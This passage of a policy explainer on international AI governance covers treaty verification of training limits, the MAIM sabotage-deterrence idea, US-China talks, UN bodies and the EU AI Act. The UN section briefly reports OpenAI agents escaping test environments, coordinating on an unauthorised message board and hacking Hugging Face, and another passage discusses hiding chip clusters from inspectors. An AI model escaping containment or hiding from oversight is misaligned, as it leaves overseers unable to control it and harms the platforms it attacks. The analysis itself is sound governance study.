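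Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a secret AI project with many researchers and chips. Biopreparat is a reason to doubt this, because it had far more staff than any AI company needs and still kept most of its secrets for about 15 years. But unlike a large AI project, it did not need unusual amounts of electricity or parts that only a few factories in the world could make.

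The draft also repeats one of the Convention's mistakes. Its surprise inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote to stop it. That rule would not work in a council of two, though. The simplest fix would be for both countries to give up, before they sign, the right to veto inspections of themselves.

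### What inspectors could check now

AI hardware, like missiles, is relatively easy to monitor, because big data centres use enormous amounts of power and their chips come from a short supply chain. AI research is harder to monitor and closer to biology, since a few people in an ordinary office can make an important discovery and the same work often has harmless uses.

How much hardware could a cheat hide? If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, then:

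*training time in seconds = size of run ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵)*

The table combines this formula with the judgement of Scher and colleagues about how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes.

| Hidden H100s | Could others find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Perhaps only with great difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
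| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government could therefore break the draft's limit in 12 days with a cluster that its rival might never find. The model would be weaker than many existing models, unless secret research had made training much more efficient. The government would need thousands of chips for months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs had passed by 2025. The low limit is best understood as a safety margin that shrinks as training methods improve.

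Finding chips that are already in use may be the hardest part. If Beijing declared 99 per cent of the roughly one million restricted chips that SemiAnalysis's estimate implies, about 10,000 would remain undeclared. It could scatter those across many sites, though that would slow training.

Inspectors would have an easier job inside a declared data centre. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables between the chips, which would still allow them to run finished models for customers but not to train a large new one. For now, this requires inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues expect that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take another two to five years to develop, and more time to install.

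Nobody yet knows how to check reliably what a finished model is being used for. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this could wait, since existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, but it has since become more urgent. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If models can do AI research, inspectors will have to distinguish that research from ordinary office work on the same chips, and slow cables won't help them do that.

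A less ambitious treaty could start sooner. It might ban only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and require governments to declare only sites with more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. Much of the checking could rely on satellite images and electricity records. Such a treaty would leave a much smaller safety margin than the MIRI draft and would need regular tightening, but it is roughly what remains of the strategy if nobody can find the small clusters.

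### Research that rivals could share

Better inspection methods would help both countries, but working on them together could give away secrets. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). For each area of safety research, they asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

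They found two areas that looked suitable. One was research on verification, such as ways to prove what a chip has been doing without revealing the data on it. The other was shared procedures for developing and testing AI safely. Joint testing of models is riskier, since a good test for dangerous abilities can reveal which abilities a model has and how to draw them out.

This argument about technical risk weakens a common objection, that any joint work on AI safety must help a rival catch up. Engineers could, for example, test a tamper-proof camera or a power meter on old chips running a model that anyone can download. The argument does not show that either government wants to cooperate.

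### When would cheating pay?

A country that believes superintelligence would escape its control has no reason to build it in secret, but would be tempted to if researchers later learned how to control it.

Suppose a country values winning at 100, a continued halt at 60, getting caught at 30 and losing control at 0. If *d* is the chance that others catch it in time, and *p* is the chance that it could control what it builds, then:

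*value of cheating = (1 − d) × p × 100 + d × 30*

If inspectors catch one in five attempts in time, a country does better by cheating than by keeping to the halt only when *p* is above 68 per cent. If they catch half, *p* must be above 90 per cent. If they catch more than about 57 per cent, cheating is worse than the halt even for a country that is certain of staying in control.

The values are invented, but a real treaty would face the same problem. The halt is meant to give researchers time to raise *p*, so the treaty would be most stable at the beginning, when superintelligence looked suicidal, and least stable when the research was about to succeed. Inspections that were adequate in the first year might therefore be too weak by the tenth.

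One remedy is to agree at the outset on what will follow the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only once a globally monitored project exists to develop AI cautiously. If both countries expected a share in that project, they would have more to gain from the halt and less from winning alone. But they would have to keep believing the promise of a share for decades, through many changes of American president.

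### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, along with more than two dozen other governments. They held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States reported that the two sides had exchanged views on safety and risk, and that it had raised China's misuse of AI. In its own account, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the UN to take the main role in governing the technology. The meeting produced no joint statement.

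On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. It was the first specific limit on AI that the two leaders had agreed on, though neither country is known to have wanted AI to make that decision.

Talks resumed under Donald Trump as part of trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published in China Daily, described the exchanges that September as candid, in-depth and constructive. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported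 that the next high-level exchange was to take place by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Most of the detail came from the American side. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements. It also contrasted Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control.

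On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set an agenda for the dialogue that covered how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the November talks had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. No separate result from that round appears to be public.

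Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent said more specifically that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to jacquesthibs.

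Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. A drone that picked its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second. The first can't literally describe current practice, because some American warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a human. Until both governments publish the same sentence, as they did after their Lima meeting, it will be hard to say what they agreed to.

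It would also be hard to check, because whether a human or a program approves a strike depends on software and procedure, neither of which is visible from space. So far, the two governments have made promises about AI that, like the Biological Weapons Convention, are hard to verify. They have not agreed to limits on large data centres, where compliance would be easiest to verify.

### What Qiushi published

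Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan, titled in English *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). In unusually direct terms, it warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival.

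According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It is good evidence that officials in Beijing can now discuss the danger openly, which the first of the four assumptions requires. It is weaker evidence about policy, because the warning is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than the leadership's.

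The essay does not call for anyone to slow down, although an American hawk might suspect that China, being behind, is talking up the danger to slow the leader. Qing complains that "unilateral" export controls and exclusive clubs of countries have damaged the trust needed to control military AI and assess risks jointly. If Beijing holds that view, export controls, Washington's main tool for staying ahead, are also making an agreement harder to reach.

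A companion article on Qiushi's website, published on 27 November, proposes red lines for AI and says that AI must always remain under human control. It suggests building trust by starting with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These are easy to agree on, but even years of joint work on flood forecasting would not show either side how to inspect a data centre. The verification research that Bucknall and colleagues recommend would be nearly as safe and much more useful.

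### Do talks lead to limits?

Sceptics have a strong case. After two and a half years of meetings, neither country has given up a chip, a model or a training run. Neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the same week, Washington tightened its chip controls, and Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the leaders disagree even about whether international rules are desirable.

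China has also never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The United States has left agreements too, including the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, so each government can find good reasons to doubt the other's commitments.

The usual reply is that nuclear arms control began with a hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Within two months they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were too hard to detect. SALT I came nine years later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology make a related case for the new channel in the title of their commentary, *Before the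 first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026).

A hotline does not always lead to limits. India and Pakistan have had one between their armies since 1971 but have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals. China and the United States already have several, and they have not always worked. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call.

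A US-China communication channel on AI could be useful even without a treaty. Qing writes that in 2026 a flaw in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that incompatible reporting rules delayed the response. A working channel could shorten such delays and keep either government from mistaking an escaped model for an attack by the other.

The talks will deserve more credit when one side accepts a term it would rather avoid. An inexpensive first step would be for each government to give the other a list of its largest data centres. START I required a similar exchange of coordinates for missile sites. An accurate list would give inspectors somewhere to start, and lying would be risky because each country's satellites can probably see most of the other's buildings already.

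## Would the threat of sabotage restrain an AI race?

The threat of sabotage could restrain an AI race only if governments could detect a dangerous project in time, were willing to attack it, and did enough damage to erase its lead. All three are doubtful, and no government appears to have adopted the idea. It has still attracted serious attention because it requires much less goodwill than a treaty or a coalition.

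### How the threat should work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt had chaired the commission that wanted a two-generation lead in chips, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time.

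Rivals would have reason to fear a state's bid for AI dominance whether or not that state could control its AI. A state that kept control could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to disarm other countries' nuclear forces. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. The most likely route to dominance is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A country with a lead of a few months when the recursion began might soon be far ahead.

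Rivals could respond in increasingly drastic ways:

1. spying on the project;
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres;
4. physical attacks on data centres or their power supply;
5. attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Ideally nobody would escalate far, because a government that expects rivals to wreck its project has little reason to start it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that current projects are easy targets. Data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. Developers could fix some of this, but only by spending time and money they need for the race.

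To keep the threat stable, governments would tell each other which projects they would attack. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting the data centres too heavily. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat would stay stable for some years, until inspections could take over much of its role.

In its simplest form, MAIM requires only that each state wants to survive. It doesn't depend on a treaty, shared values, trust, China becoming more like the United States, or America's allies staying loyal. This makes it attractive to people who doubt that democracies will act together or that Washington and Beijing would honour an agreement. It also conflicts with the entente strategy, because MAIM implies that China would attack a coalition that was one or two years ahead.

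MAIM replaces those beliefs about states with five others, all load-bearing:

- Only a few rivals matter, and they are of roughly similar strength.
- Each can see how far the others have got.
- Each can disable a rival's project in time.
- Each can do so without starting a war.
- Governments control their own AI developers and weigh risks cautiously.

Russia is a problem for the first of these. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. As for control over developers, American companies make many of the important decisions about AI, but the order on Fable 5 showed that Washington can stop one within hours. Caution is harder to count on, because leaders who believe the loser of the race will be subjugated may take risks they would normally refuse.

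### When would a bid for dominance pay?

The values from the treaty example also work here: 100 for a successful bid, 60 for holding back while rivals do the same, and 30 for a wrecked project. To stop the bid, a rival has to notice it in time, dare to attack, and do lasting damage:

*s = chance of noticing × chance of daring × chance of lasting damage*

*value of bidding = (1 − s) × 100 + s × 30*

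As with cheating on the treaty, bidding is no longer worthwhile once *s* is above about 57 per cent. If the three chances are equal, each has to be about 83 per cent for *s* to reach that level.

| Situation | Value of bidding | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| All three chances are 90 per cent | 49 | 60 |
| The chance of noticing in time falls to 50 per cent | 72 | 60 |
| Sabotage only delays success by weeks, making it worth 95 | 96 | 60 |

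In the middle row, the other two chances stay at 90 per cent, but bidding is still the better choice. In the bottom row, better spying would not help, because bidding would still be worth 95 even if the rival noticed and attacked every time.

Whether a delay is long enough depends on how far ahead the leader is. If the lead is seven months, the average gap that Epoch AI measured, an attack that delays the leader by six weeks still leaves it more than five months ahead. The rival would need about five such attacks to erase the lead, and the leader would learn from each one.

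Fear of losing control of AI strengthens the threat of sabotage, as it strengthens a treaty. If an unstopped bid has a 30 per cent chance of ending in loss of control, an outcome valued at 0, the rival needs to stop only one bid in four to make holding back the better choice. That holds even when detection is late.

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND raised a more basic objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a country loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged. If holding back were also worth only 30, a country would have nothing to lose by bidding. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would apply to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so a country that held back could keep the rest of its AI. This is a good answer if rivals can tell permitted research from forbidden research.

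### Would a rival notice in time?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the threat of sabotage would restrain a race. Like treaty inspectors, spies can count chips more easily than they can spot a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Misjudging a rival's progress in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new method and lose the race. Each side would also have a reason to strike first, because it would know that the other might strike on a false alarm.

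A recursion may not have a clear beginning either. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), expects AI to take over AI research gradually, so that no single step justifies an attack. Zhipu's wish for a "fully self-training" model is a step in that direction, but it would hardly justify a missile strike. Abecassis also considers the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

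Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone can see the damage after an attack on a power grid, whereas a government that sabotages an AI project has to act before any harm occurs, when the project may still turn out to be harmless.

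### Would it attack, and would the damage last?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted them. These games are weak evidence, since their designers decide how well sabotage works.

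States also have less reason to attempt sabotage that is unlikely to work. Suppose China thinks an American project has a 30 per cent chance of producing American dominance. China values that dominance at 20, the present balance at 60 and a nuclear war at 0, so waiting is worth 48. An attack that always works but carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war is worth 54, so China should attack. If the attack works only one time in four, its value falls to 46 and China should wait. If China puts the chance of American dominance at only 10 per cent, waiting is worth 56, and China should wait even if the attack would always work.

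Sabotage could carry a substantial risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The risk of war would grow if developers learned to protect their systems from hackers. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that only the threat of missile attacks would then remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

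Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. China's own nuclear programme is a less encouraging precedent. American officials considered attacking it in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China, unlike the Soviet Union, could not have devastated the United States. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

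### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney compare the two on seven points and find MAIM weaker or more uncertain on all of them. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
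| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress that looks threatening |
| What others can observe | Missile launches, and the shock waves from underground tests | Data centres, but not the tests and research inside them |
| Whether the means of response survive | Submarines can retaliate after a first strike | A state with superintelligence might block any sabotage |
| Whether the response works | Almost certainly | Unclear, because developers can rebuild or move |

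Wildeford and Delaney add that a saboteur may be hard to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this does not matter, because MAIM relies on stopping a project rather than retaliating for an attack. They are right that an anonymous attack can still stop a project. But acting first makes the other differences more serious, because a government has to judge an unfinished project correctly and disable it before its owner can resist.

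Michael Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors at RAND, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the superpowers avoided war during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. He and his colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway and that MAIM would make it more manageable. Agreed warnings and gradual responses would probably help, but a public doctrine of striking first could still make each side more nervous.

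Nuclear weapons may also weaken the original motive for sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. If so, a country could fall behind in AI without being at its rival's mercy. But the paper also warns that an unjustified fear of losing the deterrent could still make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

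### Has any government adopted the idea?

There is little sign that the threat of sabotage would restrain an AI race. Mazarr wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to see AI as a race towards one decisive moment. American officials assumed they would stay ahead, while most reports on China described officials as expecting a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Concern has since grown. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister wrote in September about serious risks from American AI to Chinese infrastructure, though this was well short of a threat to attack data centres.

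Some American proposals seek to deter sabotage rather than rely on it for stability. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, with responses, such as sanctions, announced in advance. It says this would fill "a significant gap", which suggests that Washington had no such strategy, let alone one that accepted sabotage as a source of stability.

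In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimated the chance that MAIM would work in practice. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. The estimate may be somewhat low because it counts only cases in which China carries out sabotage, and a fully successful threat would make the sabotage unnecessary.

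RAND researchers have proposed safer ways to handle the same fears. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. These plans would reduce the temptation to strike first but do little to stop a country from building an AI it couldn't control.

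The United States can't fully pursue both approaches, because resilience protects the data centres that MAIM needs to leave exposed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security under MAIM would have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage it. A laboratory may not be able to keep its defences within that range for long, especially as AI makes hackers more capable.

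If governments can't see or stop a recursion in time, part of MAIM can still work. Abecassis recommends setting the limits much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could then see a violation months before it produced anything dangerous, and would have time to try sanctions before sabotage. But both countries would have to give up some useful AI and agree on how many chips to allow.

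## Can other states and international bodies act if the great powers do not?

Other states can test AI models, share warnings and set conditions for selling AI in their markets, but they cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model. By December 2026 they had produced a UN scientific panel, an EU law and several declarations, none of which limits how powerful a model anyone may build.

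Proposals that rely on a treaty between the United States and China, or on a threat of sabotage, leave every other country waiting on those two governments. Some countries have worked through international bodies instead, which assumes the great powers will at least tolerate common rules. The EU has tried to spread its rules by making them a condition of access to its market, which assumes companies will not leave and regulators will hold firm. Middle powers have begun to form coalitions, which assumes they own something the leaders in AI need.

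### What the summits promised and delivered

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | Who signed | Main promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | An expert report on the science of AI safety | Experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published it in January 2025 |
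| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries, without China, and the EU; 16 companies, later 20 | Governments would propose thresholds for severe risk. Companies would publish safety frameworks by the next summit and would not build or release a model whose risks they could not keep within limits | Governments agreed no thresholds. About a dozen of the 20 companies had published frameworks by March 2025 |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Donors started a $400 million fund for public-interest AI |
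| Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations | Secure and trustworthy AI, with widely shared benefits | Voluntary projects |

The promises became weaker as more countries signed. The count of Delhi signatories comes from Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a higher total of 91. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) also describes a shift in focus from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits, and TIME considered the summit as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. China endorsed the declaration but was almost absent from the event. The United States signed in Delhi after refusing to sign in Paris, but this is weak evidence that it will tolerate common rules, because the Delhi text required nothing.

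Governments kept the Bletchley promise best, but it was the easiest to keep because it took only some money and the experts' time. The companies' promises in Seoul mattered more because they had a deadline and covered whether to build a model at all. But each company set its own limits and could change them later.

### The UN's panel, dialogue and deadline

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue where every country can discuss how to govern it. BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* notes that the resolution is not binding. According to UN India, the panel's 40 experts come from different regions and disciplines. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

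In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In September it described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts this and adds that 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

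On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The speakers included Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the company that the agents had hacked. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Altman said laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

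The great powers were less enthusiastic about common rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China's ambassador called for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and safety. China can support a UN process at little risk because it has a veto in the Security Council and the General Assembly cannot force it to do anything.

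In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva by complaining that companies were running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier models and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

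A year is a short time to negotiate an AI framework, but it is possible. Governments negotiated the UN climate convention in about 15 months in 1991 and 1992 by leaving binding emission targets for later. An AI framework written that quickly would probably leave out binding targets too. UN Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to meet the deadline.

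Poorer countries want something in return for supporting controls on AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants in Barbados backed an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar exchange by offering countries without nuclear weapons help with nuclear power. This would be harder to repeat with AI, because the same chips can be used in a hospital or for a dangerous training run.

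### An IAEA or a CERN for AI

In spring 2023 Altman and two other founders of OpenAI proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and Guterres soon supported the idea. Within a year the search for a single institution had faded, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper argued that the problems and organisations were too varied, and the political climate too hostile, for one institution to govern AI. It predicted a "regime complex" instead, meaning many overlapping bodies with none in charge, and this forecast has been fairly good so far. It also warned that rivals could each set up their own body, and in July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members.

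The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA opened in 1957 only after both superpowers had agreed to it. Chatham House sees no such agreement on AI. It argues that the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training methods.

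A more cautious version of the idea returned in September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capabilities. Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at first, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The original signatories had different forms of government, ranging from Germany and Kenya to Kazakhstan and Bahrain, and included none of the five permanent members of the Security Council.

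Proposals modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, need less permission from the great powers. Twelve European governments pooled their money to found CERN in 1954, and a group of countries could pay for shared AI computing in the same way. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, drew the comparison with CERN in February 2025 when she announced plans for AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres). According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the Commission invited bids for up to seven of them in July 2026, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for €20 billion from investors.

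The full €30 billion is about $35 billion, or 5 per cent of what five American companies may invest in 2026 alone. CERN never had to compete with companies spending 20 times as much. A shared laboratory could still do useful safety research, which often needs less compute than training a frontier model, but the gigafactories are mainly meant to help Europe compete.

### Can Europe make rules for everyone?

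The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread to other countries. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, and making one product for the whole world may be cheaper than making two versions. Governments elsewhere may then copy the rules.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, might spread in this way. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine developers who break these rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

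In July 2025 experts appointed by the European Commission completed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the Act, though the code itself is non-binding and vulnerable to political pressure, which is why Chatham House dismisses it.

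The companies that signed agreed to keep a safety framework, to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, and to let outsiders evaluate many of those models. Several had already written frameworks because of the promises in Seoul, so the Act explains only part of this change. The Act's clearest contribution is a regulator that can demand documents and fine a company for withholding them.

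Companies have threatened to leave Europe more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating there if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. When Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country that spring, the company added privacy controls and restored the service in about four weeks. Meta did withhold some of its models from the EU in 2024, though it was more worried about privacy law than about the AI Act.

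Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks taxes are less likely to drive laboratories abroad than people claim, because few other places can offer the talent, data centres and energy they need. If he is right, American laboratories would not move to Europe to escape rules at home, so Europe's influence over them comes mostly from their European customers.

That influence has a limit. Suppose a company makes $3 billion a year in profit from Europe and $17 billion elsewhere. It will obey a European rule only if doing so costs less than the $3 billion it would lose by leaving.

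| Condition for selling in Europe | Yearly cost to the company | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Test each model and report its risks | $0.1 billion | Obeys, probably everywhere |
| Wait three months before releasing a model in Europe | $0.75 billion | Obeys in Europe and releases the model elsewhere at once |
| Stop selling and developing AI everywhere for three months | $5 billion | Leaves Europe |

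The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Governments can use market access to make companies test and disclose, because this costs little, but they cannot use it to make companies slow down, because that is expensive. Market access also gives them no leverage over a model that a company uses only internally, or over a Chinese developer with few European customers.

The EU has partly retreated on its AI Act. The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, after complaints from industry and pressure from Washington, the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Parliament and the member states then agreed to move most of these rules to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery to August 2028. They left in place the rules for powerful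 general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those in August 2026.

Chatham House says the Brussels Effect has yet to appear in AI, and few governments have copied the EU's AI Act closely. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also sets special duties for high-impact uses, but its largest fine is only about $20,000. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, much as the European code does, though it may owe more to California's failed SB 1047. But Chatham House understates the effect on companies, because most of the leading Western ones have accepted some kind of European oversight.

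### What do middle powers have to bargain with?

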